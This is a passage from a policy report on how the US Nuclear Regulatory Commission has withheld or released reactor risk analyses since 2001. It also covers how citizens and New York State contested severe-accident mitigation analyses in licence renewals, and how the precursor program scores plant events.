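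Many older papers remained on library shelves. Until 1999 the NRC paid more than 80 libraries near nuclear sites to keep collections of its documents, and most of the libraries kept them after the funding ended. In 2006 Congressman Bart Gordon asked why the agency had left sensitive papers there. Reyes (2006) replied in *Review of NRC's Handling of Sensitive Unclassified Information Following September 11, 2001* that the libraries held only a small amount of sensitive information and that it was too old to be of much use to an attacker. One NRC employee had removed the collection from the public library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick plant, and the agency had returned it.

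This was a sensible use of the agency's time, but it weakens the case for having taken papers of the same age off the website. The best remaining argument for removing them is that an attacker abroad could search a website more easily than a library in Pottstown.

### An awkward rule

By July 2003 the NRC staff wanted to release most risk documents again. Their proposal, COMSECY-03-0036, would have exempted from withholding those that gave general insights into a plant's risk and did not concern its security or its condition at the time. *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004) later summarised their reasons. The information was already public elsewhere, and withholding it was "increasingly awkward" as the agency used risk insights in more of its routine decisions. The NRC would have been justifying relaxed requirements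 with calculations it refused to publish.

Two of the three commissioners rejected the proposal in spring 2004. *Update on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information* (Travers and Diaz, 2003) includes the proposal and their comments, which show that they thought the existing standard was too lax. Nils Diaz, the chairman, wanted to withhold anything that "could be useful" to an attacker. Edward McGaffigan had voted for the 2002 criteria but changed his mind, partly because other federal agencies had since adopted broader definitions of sensitive information.

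McGaffigan was also convinced that the NRC was publishing things it shouldn't. Some of the strongest evidence for tighter rules came from Lochbaum, a critic who wanted more risk assessments published. He had sent the staff several examples of such material from the agency's online library, mostly details of emergency response. According to the NRC's reply to him, he had written to the agency in August 2003 about its control of sensitive information.

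Jeffrey Merrifield, who supported the staff, objected that the NRC might now withhold entire documents it had always made public (Travers and Merrifield 2003, another copy of the same *Update*). The public could not see this argument at the time. The NRC released the votes fourteen years later, according to its index, *VR-COMSECY-03-0036* (2018).

### What came back in 2004

In May 2004 the commissioners told the staff to withhold information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to an adversary. This standard made it easier to withhold documents, but when the staff worked out the details that October, in SECY-04-0191, they cleared most risk documents for release.

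They could do this because the new test also took into account whether an attacker could get the information elsewhere. Reyes thought hiding the list of a plant's important safety systems would have "little or no benefit", since anyone could find it in published literature. He saw a stronger argument for hiding the combinations of failures that lead to core damage, but those were public too.

On 25 October, before the commissioners had voted, the agency blocked public access to its entire online library to search it for sensitive papers. Merrifield pointed out that this was the second such removal since the attacks (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2004). The commissioners approved the new guidance on 9 November. They told the staff to restore the appropriate documents quickly (Vietti-Cook, *Staff Requirements*, 2004).

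NRC's *Withholding Criteria*, a set of slides the agency prepared for the industry soon afterwards, listed the old plant examinations, risk-informed licensing decisions and precursor analyses among the documents to release "w/ caution". The caution applied to anything that revealed a new or temporary weakness. The staff would continue to withhold detailed layout drawings, studies of how a plant might be attacked, and detailed computer models. They would also withhold reports that important equipment was out of service until that information was out of date.

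The public regained access to these documents largely because the regulator needed to use them openly. Outsiders had complained since 2001, but the staff justified the release by citing the agency's own convenience and saying it was pointless to hide what was already known.

The exception for computer models became more important over time. The 2004 guidance had cleared the inspectors' notebooks for public release. These notebooks, successors to worksheets like the one Lochbaum had shown the advisory committee for Indian Point 2, estimated only to an order of magnitude how much a problem raised the CDF. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later replaced them with the SPAR models, which represent individual components. The change gave its analysts a better tool but deprived the public of a kind of document it had been allowed to read, even though the secrecy rules had not changed again.

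### The case for withholding

A PRA lists the combinations of failures that would damage the core. Most of these combinations have low frequencies because the failures are unlikely to coincide by chance, but a saboteur could try to cause them together. Someone with the working model could also test many combinations to see which ones mattered. Another worry, which lawyers call the mosaic argument, is that an attacker could piece together useful information from documents that are each harmless alone. The commissioners asked an NRC task force to examine this possibility.

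Reyes countered that guards and physical barriers are the main protection, and that secrecy about the design is at best an obstacle, and less of one the more attackers already know. He thought it might sometimes be better to assume the information was out and strengthen the plant's security. Tight controls on information could even make plants less safe if they stopped an owner's staff from sharing what they knew.

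The security argument for secrecy is convincing for layout drawings and current equipment outages, which would help an attacker and which few critics need. It is weak for ten-year-old summaries. Working models are harder to judge, because both critics and attackers could use them to see what happens if one more thing fails. Reyes mentioned a partial solution already used in licensing hearings, where the NRC may have to give the parties sensitive documents under a protective order that forbids them to pass the documents on.

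How the agency summarises information also matters. In September 2004 the NRC (2004) announced that it would stop publishing the results of its security inspections. In 2006 it agreed to release some of them again, as EHS Today reported in *NRC Increases the Amount of Security-Related Info Released* (2006). The NRC reported ten findings from 66 mock attacks over three years, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008) asked for a small improvement, yearly totals. One finding in the first year and six in the last would mean something very different from the reverse, and the group argued that revealing the trend would not help an enemy.

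### Hidden fire-protection papers

The best-documented loss from the 2004 guidance is public access to papers on fire protection and emergency planning. NRC staff expected most of these papers to be harmless, but decided to mark incoming ones as non-public and review them if somebody asked. The NRC's online library did not list them, so people could not know what to ask for.

Lochbaum learned of the practice from an NRC manager in 2014, after briefing the commissioners on fire protection without having seen the papers. He requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and that October the agency released hundreds. Lochbaum reported in *Senseless Deprivation* (2014) that he had found no redactions in them and that the owners had not asked for confidentiality.

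Some were requests to relax or revise requirements, which the NRC had approved while the requests themselves were hidden:

| Plant | Date of the hidden paper | NRC's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Oconee | June 2006, request to amend fire-protection requirements | February 2008 |
| Turkey Point | July 2006, answers to NRC questions about an exemption | September 2006 |
| Browns Ferry | November 2006, request to revise fire-protection requirements | April 2007 |

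The law lets the public comment on or contest changes to a licence. The NRC normally announces applications for such changes in the Federal Register, so people could have known about some of these requests, but they could not have read the owners' reasons. Lochbaum did not show that public access to those reasons would have changed any of the decisions. Keeping the papers from the public for up to ten years is still hard to defend, because the agency had predicted that most of them would not be sensitive.

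### Risk calculations as grounds for relaxing requirements

Meanwhile, owners had found a new use for their unpublished models. Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued by the NRC in 1998 and last revised in 2018, explains how an owner can use a PRA to support a change to its licence. The owner might want to test a valve less often, as at Duane Arnold, or to keep the plant running longer while a safety pump is under repair. The NRC describes this route as voluntary, and an owner can still argue for a change using traditional engineering methods.

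The guide sets limits on how much a change may add to a plant's CDF and LERF, all per reactor-year:

| Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Very small. The NRC will consider it without a figure for the plant's total risk, unless there are signs that the total is well above the working values |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Small. The NRC will consider it if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
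| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | The NRC will not normally consider it |

If 100 reactors each added the maximum of 10⁻⁵ per year to their core damage frequency (CDF), the country could expect one extra core damage accident every 1,000 years. Several small changes could also add up to a large one, so under the guide, owners should consider the cumulative effect of changes.

Besides adding little risk, a change must comply with the regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption. It must also preserve defence in depth (several independent layers of protection) and leave adequate safety margins, and the owner must monitor what happens afterwards. The staff can refuse a request on these grounds. In 2001 they concluded that Davis-Besse's request to run longer before an inspection was unacceptable, according to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, though their conclusion didn't settle the matter.

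The limits give owners a financial reason to keep their total CDF below 10⁻⁴. Watts Bar's owner could ask for an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ with its recalculated CDF, but such a request would probably have failed with the first estimate. Under the guide, the total is meant to include fires, earthquakes and shutdown accidents, but an owner that has not modelled one of these may instead give a qualitative argument that its contribution is small.

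An outsider can usually read the application, the NRC's questions, the owner's answers and the NRC's written evaluation. Together, these documents give the calculated increase in risk, the main assumptions and often the unresolved criticisms from peer reviewers, as in Callaway's case. The outsider cannot run the model to test the result.

The invented pipe break from the start of this report shows why that matters. Suppose the owner asks to test the shared electrical panel less often, and its chance of failure doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If the analysts forgot that both cooling systems depend on the panel, the model will show no increase in risk from this accident. The true increase is about 0.001 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, so this one type of accident uses up the whole allowance for a very small change. The NRC's staff might catch the mistake with their SPAR model, but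 the public can see neither that model nor the owner's.

These uses have grown. The NRC's list of risk-informed work on operating reactors includes a rule that lets owners sort equipment by its importance to safety and apply lighter requirements to the less important items. Some owners also have permission to calculate, within limits, how long a piece of equipment may stay out of service. The public can read the application for that permission, but owners make the later calculations at the plant, without submitting a new application each time.

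### What the public can obtain in 2026

The 2004 guidance is still in force. The NRC's current web page, *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, refers staff and owners to it, and the staff update its examples from time to time. More general instructions from the NRC (2024) list reactor licensing records, advisory committee papers and technical reports among the documents the agency routinely releases after removing sensitive information.

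| Type of record | Public access |
|---|---|
| Owners' examinations from the 1990s | Generally releasable after screening |
| An owner's current PRA model | No |
| Applications to change a licence, with the risk results they rely on | Yes, except for proprietary or security-related parts |
| The NRC's precursor analyses of plant events | Generally releasable after screening |
| SPAR and other detailed computer models | No |
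| Detailed layout drawings and studies of possible attacks | No |
| Reports of important equipment out of service | Once they no longer describe the plant's current state |

Anyone can also file a request under the Freedom of Information Act, though the NRC can refuse to release security-related material.

The agency still publishes some new risk studies of its own. In June 2025 it invited comments on two draft reports about accidents in spent fuel pools, according to PRIA's *NRC Opens Nuclear Plant Spent-Fuel Pool Risk Reports for Review* (2025).

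People near a proposed reactor may be able to learn more about its risks than people near an old one can. PRIA's *Interim Staff Guidance* (2026) describes new instructions, in effect since 2 March 2026, on the risk and severe-accident information companies should include when they apply to build a light-water reactor, the type all current American plants use. The NRC routinely releases construction permit applications, so neighbours should be able to read at least a summary of the risk before construction starts.

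## Contesting accident-mitigation analyses in licence renewal hearings

People living near an older plant could learn most about its current risk when the owner applied to renew its licence. A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20. From 1996, most owners who wanted an extension had to file a severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMA) analysis, comparing the cost of possible improvements with the accident harm they would prevent. The risk model behind the analysis stayed private, but the analysis was public, and people admitted to the licensing hearing could challenge it.

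### A lawsuit over Limerick

The requirement began with the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, 25 miles from Philadelphia. Limerick Ecology Action, a citizens' group, challenged the plant's full-power licence before the Third Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court. The group argued that the NRC had broken the National Environmental Policy Act by not adequately considering design changes that would limit the harm from a severe accident.

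The NRC had already found that Limerick adequately protected the public, as the Atomic Energy Act requires. According to ELR's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989), a digest of the ruling, the court held that this finding did not excuse the agency from environmental review. A plant can be safe enough to license under the Act and still lack an inexpensive improvement that would prevent a lot of harm, and environmental law required the NRC to consider such improvements.

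The court also wanted the review to be specific to each site, because the consequences of a severe accident depend largely on where the plant is. New York quoted this reasoning 25 years later in its *Petition for Review of Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Decision LBP-13-13* (2014).

The NRC published its analysis of Limerick six months after the ruling. Its staff reported finding no significant new information that bore on the plant's licence. They did similar reviews before licensing Comanche Peak in Texas and Watts Bar in Tennessee.

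The agency at first proposed not to require a SAMA analysis for licence renewals, partly because it considered the environmental risk from severe accidents low. After the Limerick ruling, the staff concluded that their reasons were "not legally sufficient" (NRC 2000). The final 1996 rule therefore required the analysis for every renewal unless the staff had already considered SAMAs for that plant.

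The analyses were published because the environmental law requires an agency to show the public, in a draft statement open to comment, what harm its decision could do and what the alternatives are. In practice, the owner put its SAMA analysis in an environmental report, and the NRC's staff checked it and published their own review. But the law controls only how the agency reaches its decision. In 1989 the Supreme Court wrote that the law "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

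Limerick Ecology Action changed the NRC's rules without using a published risk result, so its victory isn't an accountability gain in the sense used here, although it gave later critics something to use.

### How an owner decides whether a change is worth its cost

The owner takes the frequency of each kind of radioactive release from its PRA, and a computer code called MACCS2 estimates the harm each would cause. According to the State of New York, the code divides the land within 50 miles of the plant into sections, and the user enters each section's population and whether it is farmed. One part of the code calculates how much radioactive material the wind carries to each section. A second part covers exposure during the first seven days, and a third covers long-term exposure, clean-up and economic losses. Multiplying the harm from each release by its frequency and adding the results gives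 the baseline risk per year.

The owner then lists candidate changes, whether new equipment, new procedures or extra training. For each one, it recalculates the risk as if the plant already had the change, puts a dollar value on the harm avoided, and compares this with the cost of the change.

Suppose a plant has only one kind of release, with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year. Each release would give the surrounding population a total dose of 2 million person-rem and cause $4 billion of damage outside the plant, including $2.5 billion for clean-up. A new pump would reduce the risk by 10% and cost $150,000. The example values dose at $2,000 per person-rem, as the NRC did when owners did most of their analyses. The other figures are invented. The last column shows what happens if clean-up costs four times as much.

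| Step | First estimate | Clean-up costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Dose risk (10⁻⁵ × 2 million person-rem) | 20 person-rem a year | 20 person-rem a year |
| Property risk (10⁻⁵ × damage) | $40,000 a year | $115,000 a year |
| Value of the dose avoided (10% × dose risk × $2,000) | $4,000 a year | $4,000 a year |
| Property cost avoided (10% × property risk) | $4,000 a year | $11,500 a year |
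| Present value over 20 years (annual total × 10.76) | $86,000 | $167,000 |
| Cost of the pump | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Verdict | Not worth its cost | Worth its cost |

The factor of 10.76 converts 20 years of equal annual savings into a single sum today. At a 7% discount rate:

(1 − e^(−0.07 × 20)) / 0.07 = 10.76

A real analysis also counts the workers' exposure, the clean-up of the plant itself and the cost of replacement electricity.

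The pump becomes justified once the clean-up cost reaches about 3.4 times the first estimate. The result is just as sensitive to some other choices. The NRC has since raised its value for a person-rem to $5,200, which on its own would bring the pump's benefit to $155,000. Doubling the accident frequency would double both kinds of saving and also justify the pump. An outsider who cannot see the PRA will struggle to argue that the frequency is wrong, but anyone can read the assumed clean-up cost and ask where it came from.

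### Getting a contention into a hearing

A critic who wants to contest an analysis has to petition the NRC, usually within 60 days of the agency's notice. A licensing board of three administrative judges decides whether to admit the petitioner and each of the petitioner's contentions. The first part is fairly easy, because boards generally presume that people who live within about 50 miles of a reactor have enough at stake. A contention has to meet six requirements. The petitioner must:

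- state a specific issue;
- briefly explain the basis for it;
- stay within the scope of the proceeding;
- show that the issue matters to the NRC's decision;
- support it with facts or expert opinion;
- show a genuine dispute with something in the application, or identify what the owner should have included.

The board can reject a contention for failing any one of these requirements. NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (2018) includes an example from the River Bend plant in Louisiana. The Sierra Club established its right to take part, but the board rejected all three of its contentions, none of which concerned accident mitigation, and the case ended. In its decision, the board repeated the NRC's description of the requirements as "strict by design".

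The requirements are meant to reserve hearings for disputes that could affect the outcome, which is reasonable. But a petitioner has to find an expert and identify specific errors before the hearing begins, and often before seeing the supporting calculations.

SAMA contentions are also hard to win because the commissioners, who hear appeals from the boards, require only that an analysis be reasonable. A critic who offers a better input still loses if the owner's was reasonable. Finding an error isn't enough either, unless correcting it would change the verdict on at least one measure. If the invented analysis had understated both the dose and the damage by 10%, correcting it would raise the pump's benefit from $86,000 to $95,000, and the owner could still reject the pump.

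It is hard to say how many SAMA contentions opponents have filed. In *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, Lyman (2016) wrote that the NRC had rejected them in "a number of previous rulings", but he gave no count. A board admitted at least part of a challenge in each of the six best-known disputes (McGuire and Catawba, Pilgrim, Seabrook, Davis-Besse, Limerick and Indian Point), but the commissioners found the analysis itself inadequate only at Indian Point. These cases got unusually far, so the success rate among all contentions filed was presumably lower than one in six.

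Challengers sometimes got a new calculation without winning their case. In 2002, opponents of renewing the McGuire and Catawba licences argued that the owner had left out the results of a government laboratory's study of how the plants' containments would perform in a severe accident. The owner supplied the missing figures, and the NRC's commissioners then dismissed the contention as moot. This case probably counts as "recalculated", although NRC staff were also looking into the point, so the opponents may not deserve all the credit.

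### Pilgrim, Seabrook and Davis-Besse

At Pilgrim, on the Massachusetts coast, a local group called Pilgrim Watch argued that MACCS2 models the wind wrongly for a coastal site, where sea breezes can turn a plume back over land. The code sends the released material in a straight line, in the direction of the prevailing wind at the time of the release, according to the NRC's 2012 decision. The board dismissed the contention without a hearing, but in 2010 the commissioners sent part of it back. After a hearing in 2011, the board ruled for the owner, and the commissioners upheld that ruling in February 2012.

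The group had a valid point about the physics, but it could not show that a better wind model would make another improvement worth its cost. Entergy (2012), which owned both Pilgrim and Indian Point, quoted the commissioners' decision at length in its defence at Indian Point. The commissioners had written that it would always be possible to think of another input or method, and that "adjudicatory hearings are not EIS editing sessions" (an EIS is an environmental impact statement). They also wrote that demanding someone rewrite the code with a different wind model went "far beyond NEPA requirements".

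The commissioners applied the same reasoning twice more in March 2012. For Seabrook in New Hampshire, they wrote that the question was whether the owner's analysis was reasonable, not whether other plausible choices existed. They also dismissed an argument about the size of radioactive particles, which mattered because small particles are harder to clean up. The opponents had relied on a 1996 report from Sandia National Laboratories, but the commissioners found nothing in it to suggest that MACCS2 assumed the wrong sizes. Nineteen days later, they narrowed the contention about Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the opponents did not win what was left of it.

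In principle this is a sensible way to read the law, because any model with hundreds of inputs will have some that a competent expert would change, and hearings on all of them would take too long. But the rulings gave owners little reason to improve an input that everyone else used. According to Lyman, the NRC had also ruled that the analyses did not need peer review, and owners "started to believe that they could get away with pretty much anything".

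### Limerick again

When Limerick's owner, Exelon, applied to renew the plant's licences in 2011, it did not have to do a new SAMA analysis. The plant was exempt because the NRC had already done one in 1989, as a result of the citizens' group's successful lawsuit over the first licence. Because of this exemption, the plant's neighbours could not demand a new analysis.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a national environmental group, argued that Exelon had left out significant new information about ways to reduce the risk. A board admitted part of this challenge in 2012, but the commissioners reversed that ruling because the group was in effect contesting the exemption. A party may not contest an NRC rule in a hearing about one plant unless the agency waives the rule, so the group asked for a waiver. In October 2013 the commissioners refused because the argument wasn't unique to Limerick,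 though they passed the group's points to the staff as comments on the environmental review. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2016.

The exemption stops opponents from reopening a finished analysis at every stage, which makes sense if little has changed but is harder to defend when the analysis is more than 20 years old. The dispute never reached the question of whether any improvements at Limerick were now worthwhile.

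### New York's case against Indian Point

The assumed cost of an accident mattered most at Indian Point. According to the State of New York, more than 17 million people lived within 50 miles of the plant, and the wind blew mainly from north to south, towards New York City. Entergy applied to renew the licences of Units 2 and 3 in April 2007, and New York petitioned to intervene that November. Sandia's *Technical Assistance in Support of the Indian Point Units 2 and 3* (2010) records that the board admitted two of the state's contentions on the SAMA analysis in July 2008, one about the cost of cleaning up and the other about the number of people at risk.

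In December 2009 Entergy submitted a new analysis that used different weather data, and in it more of the candidate changes looked worth their cost. The state repeated its clean-up contention against the new version and added two contentions about these changes. The board admitted the contentions in June 2010.

Entergy had estimated the cost of each change only roughly and planned to prepare engineering estimates later for those that passed the first comparison. In July 2011 the board ruled for New York on this point without a hearing. It held that the work had to be completed, and that the NRC's staff had to give a rational reason if they meant to renew the licences without requiring changes that were clearly worth their cost. The order did not require Entergy to install anything, but Entergy later supplied more detailed estimates. This is a documented second-grade gain, because the state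 used the published results to get the calculations finished.

The population dispute was less productive. Entergy expected 19.2 million people to live within 50 miles by 2035. New York thought this figure left people out, including commuters and residents the census had missed. Entergy tested the effect of adding both groups, and the board eventually accepted its figures. The state was right that a city's daytime population matters. But if the count was wrong by only a few per cent, the benefits would change by about the same percentage, as in the pump example, while an error in the clean-up cost could be much larger.

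### Ninety days and a missing report

New York's first version of the clean-up contention would probably have failed. It was mostly about particle sizes and relied on the same 1996 Sandia report that the commissioners would later find unpersuasive in the Seabrook case. By the hearing in late 2012, the state had a better argument about two inputs, the time decontamination would take and its cost for land other than farms.

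Entergy had taken both values from Sample Problem A, an example in the MACCS2 user's guide that describes a reactor in rural Virginia. In that example, decontamination took an average of 90 days. The State of New York calculated that finishing the job in that time around Indian Point would take 1.5 million workers, and pointed to the much slower clean-up under way after Fukushima. Its expert witness, François Lemay, proposed several alternatives, with decontamination times of up to 30 years. The state argued that using inputs that fitted the area around the plant could increase the estimated cost of a severe accident as much as sevenfold.

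Entergy replied that experts had reviewed the values since the late 1980s and that the NRC still used them in its own studies. It said MACCS2 was meant to model the work needed before people could move back, not every later job, such as further decontamination of a school. It also objected that some of Lemay's sources dealt with nuclear weapons and "dirty bombs", that his cost estimates differed from one another by a factor of ten, and that he could use his higher values only by altering the code. These criticisms were fair, and Lemay's figure of 30 years was well outside what the code was built to handle.

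Entergy's argument about New York City was weaker. It objected that the city made up only about 2% of the area in the analysis, and that Lemay had increased costs there without reducing them elsewhere. But most of the cost of an accident depends on people and buildings, and the city had more than 8 million of the 17 million people living within 50 miles. Entergy's stronger point was that the code already used local population figures, so the estimated costs did increase with population. New York replied that the cost of cleaning high-rise districts grows faster than their population.

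The state's most damaging discovery was that the cost figures came from an unpublished paper that neither Entergy nor the NRC's staff could find. Owners and the NRC's staff had defended the figures by citing NUREG-1150, the five-plant study that replaced the Reactor Safety Study. The state followed the citations further back to a 1984 Sandia paper, which the reference list describes as "to be published". The state also produced internal NRC documents in which people questioned where the values came from.

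Challengers at Pilgrim and Seabrook had argued that another method would be better, whereas New York could argue that nobody was able to check whether the method in use was any good. Other owners used the same figures, but this did not help Entergy because they had all taken them from the same missing paper.

The board ruled against New York in November 2013. It accepted that the original source was missing but thought that later reviewers of the larger study had in effect checked the values. In its petition to the commissioners, the state complained that the decision "reads as if Fukushima never happened" and didn't mention a 1990 NRC-commissioned study that estimated accident costs specifically for Indian Point. The state found that the NRC had assumed 365 days for decontamination in a study of spent fuel pools. Entergy replied that the figure was irrelevant to its own analysis, and the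 board refused to reopen the case.

### The commissioners' reversal

On 4 May 2016 the commissioners unanimously reversed the board's decision on the clean-up inputs, in an order known as CLI-16-07. They normally defer to a board's findings of fact, but they wrote that this decision contained "obvious material factual errors", as quoted in Long Island Exchange's *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision by Federal NRC Commissioners to Require Re-Analysis*. They told the NRC's staff to add sensitivity analyses with other values for the time and cost of decontamination, to see whether any verdicts changed.

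New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said the commissioners had agreed that Entergy and the staff "systematically undercounted" the cost of an accident. His claim goes further than the order to test other values. World Nuclear News' *NRC calls for re-evaluation of Indian Point data* (2016) described the ruling more narrowly, as a reversal on certain inputs that the staff would re-evaluate. World Nuclear News belongs to the industry's trade association and had its own reason to play the ruling down, but its description is closer to what the commissioners ordered.

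The ruling was still unusual. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, praised it as a victory for sound science and noted that all other renewal applicants had used the same values, adjusted for inflation. He hoped that owners and the NRC's staff would now choose more realistic inputs. The ruling didn't require anyone to redo the analyses for plants whose licences the NRC had already renewed.

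This ruling came eight and a half years after New York's first petition. Few citizens' groups could have paid for a case like New York's, which involved a team of lawyers from the attorney general's office, an environmental scientist, a specialist consulting firm and more than 100 exhibits.

### The closure agreement

On 9 January 2017, eight months after the ruling, the state, Entergy and the environmental group Riverkeeper signed the *Indian Point Agreement* (2017). Entergy agreed to close Unit 2 in 2020 and Unit 3 in 2021, and its opponents agreed to drop their challenges to the renewals.

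The evidence that the SAMA contention closed the plant is weak. Entergy said that its decision was "driven by economics", mainly low electricity prices and rising operating costs. It calculated that every $10 fall in the price of a megawatt-hour cost such a plant about $160 million a year in revenue, far more than any likely bill for sensitivity analyses. A company might prefer to blame the market rather than its opponents, but the NRC had not threatened to refuse renewal because of the SAMA analysis. New York's governor had also wanted the plant shut for years, and the state was fighting it over environmental permits. The SAMA dispute was therefore one of several, though the ruling may have strengthened the state's position in the negotiations.

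The agreement also reduced the practical value of the new analysis, because an improvement prevents harm only while the plant is running. At a plant with four years left, the present-value factor is 3.49 instead of 10.76. Even with the higher clean-up cost, the hypothetical pump's benefit would then be about $54,000, which would no longer justify its $150,000 cost. In February 2017 Entergy amended its application to ask for shorter renewals.

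The NRC staff finished their work anyway and published it in *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (2018), a second supplement to the original review of Indian Point. The NRC renewed the licences that September, until 2024 for Unit 2 and 2025 for Unit 3. Both reactors closed on the earlier dates in the agreement.

New York therefore achieved a second-grade gain, "recalculated", on clean-up as well as on the engineering estimates. The link between the state's challenge and the recalculation is unusually clear, because the commissioners ordered new work on the two inputs that the state had contested and the staff had defended. There is no comparable evidence that the contention led to a physical change at the plant.

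### Analysis without a duty to act

Winning a SAMA contention outright would not have forced Entergy to install anything. Lyman explains that the NRC does not require owners to make any of the changes, even those whose benefits exceed their costs. The agency holds that its safety regulations already provide adequate protection, so these changes are extras. If it decides that one is necessary for safety, it can require it through its ordinary oversight of operating plants, whether or not the licence is up for renewal.

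This division has some logic, because the NRC's safety review for a renewal is about how the plant will age, and most SAMA candidates have nothing to do with ageing. A cheap improvement to a cooling system would be as useful the year before the renewal as the year after. But the division also means that a critic can spend years proving that a change would be worth its cost, and the owner can agree and still do nothing. To require the change, the NRC would normally have to show that it passed the backfit rule's test, and being worth its cost is not enough for that.

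The board's 2011 order came closest to closing this gap, because it would have made the staff explain why they were not requiring the worthwhile changes. The NRC's environmental regulations similarly require the agency to state, when it makes a decision, whether it has taken all practicable measures within its jurisdiction to avoid environmental harm and, if not, to explain why. A regulator can still ignore a cheap improvement, though having to give its reasons in public may make that harder.

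### Less room for challenges by 2026

The exemption in the 1996 rule was bound to reduce the number of new analyses over time, and many plants are now applying for a second extension, to 80 years. In 2024 the agency went further and reclassified severe accidents as a generic issue for licence renewals. It reasoned that plants' risks had fallen and that more plant-by-plant studies were unlikely to find significant improvements worth their cost. Opponents need a waiver to contest a generic finding in a hearing on one plant, and that requirement stopped the challenge at Limerick.

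The NRC may be right that most of the cheap improvements have been found, but it based this conclusion partly on analyses in which owners had used the untraceable clean-up costs. If those costs were too low, the analyses made improvements look less worthwhile than they are.

Changes outside the agency have also weakened the legal basis for challenges like New York's. The state had relied partly on government-wide regulations that called for "accurate scientific analysis" in environmental statements, which the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew in 2025. In May of that year the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies about the scope and detail of environmental reviews. Limerick Ecology Action won in court after losing before the NRC, but a group in that position now has less chance of winning.

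On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to rewrite its regulations, including those on environmental reviews, and to streamline its public hearings. The order also sets a one-year limit for final decisions on applications to keep existing reactors running. The NRC has until November 2026 to issue the final rules.

Those rules will determine how much of the right to a hearing remains. A shorter process would spare owners a renewal as long as Indian Point's, which took 11 years, though much of that time had little to do with accident mitigation. But New York needed eight months to get its first contentions admitted and another four years to reach a hearing. If the NRC keeps to a one-year limit and does not let hearings continue after the licence is renewed, an opponent would have little time to trace a number back through 30 years of citations.

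## Checking predicted risk against recorded plant events

An analyst can use plant records to test a predicted accident frequency without a hearing or access to the owner's risk model. Core damage is too rare to provide much evidence, but pumps fail and power lines go down every year, and the analyst can estimate how close each of these events came to core damage.

The NRC has made such estimates since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program, which it started on the advice of the Lewis group. A precursor is a recorded event or fault whose estimated chance of leading to core damage exceeds a set threshold.

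### From an event report to a probability

Owners must report certain failures and disturbances to the NRC. In NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the agency describes what happens next. Its staff screen every report and set most of them aside. What they calculate for the rest depends on the kind of event:

- If something happened that could begin an accident, such as a loss of power from the grid, they estimate the chance that it would have ended in core damage. This is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP).
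- If equipment was broken but nothing happened that called for it, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. This is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP).

In both cases, the analysts take a risk model of the plant and mark whatever failed as failed. They leave equipment that worked at its usual chance of failing, because otherwise every event that ended safely would score zero.

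In the hypothetical example from the start of this report, the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and each of the two cooling systems fails one time in 100.

| Recorded event (invented) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe breaks and both cooling systems are available | 0.01 × 0.01 | CCDP = 10⁻⁴ |
| The pipe breaks and high-pressure injection fails | 1 × 0.01 | CCDP = 10⁻² |
| High-pressure injection is broken for three months, but no pipe breaks | 0.25 years × (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁷) | ΔCDP ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

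In the last row, 10⁻⁵ is the yearly CDF from pipe breaks with the injection system broken, and 10⁻⁷ is the usual figure.

A fault counts as a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The threshold is usually higher for an event that could begin an accident, to exclude routine shutdowns. For these events, the NRC uses either 10⁻⁶ or the CCDP that plant would have if it permanently lost its main feedwater and condenser with all safety equipment intact, whichever is higher. The NRC calls a precursor "important" from 10⁻⁴ and "significant" from 10⁻³, and it uses significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

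For many faults, the staff adopt the colour that NRC inspectors have already given the problem instead of making a new calculation. White means a ΔCDP of at least 10⁻⁶, yellow at least 10⁻⁵ and red at least 10⁻⁴. The staff do their own analysis if the event could have started an accident, if several faults overlapped, or if the inspectors never produced a risk figure. They use the NRC's SPAR models, which the public cannot see, but anyone can search the final analyses in an online database by plant, year or type of equipment.

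### South Texas, Waterford and Sequoyah

On 24 July 2024, Unit 1 of the South Texas plant lost power from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically, and its emergency diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The owner reported the event, and the NRC did its own analysis because a loss of grid power can begin an accident. The analysts treated the loss of power as certain and estimated the probability that the remaining equipment would fail. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 250,000, which was high enough to class the event as a precursor.

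That October, a relief valve at the same reactor was found to have been out of order for exactly one year. The NRC's preliminary ΔCDP was 3 × 10⁻⁶. Because the fault lasted one year, the reactor's CDF must have been about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year higher than normal during that year.

In March 2024, a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and burned for 41 minutes, damaging a second transformer, so half the plant's safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. The CCDP was 6 × 10⁻⁶, higher than South Texas's but below Waterford's own threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the fire didn't count as a precursor. Such differences make plants harder to compare by their number of precursors, though Hunter lists the rejected events with the reason for each.

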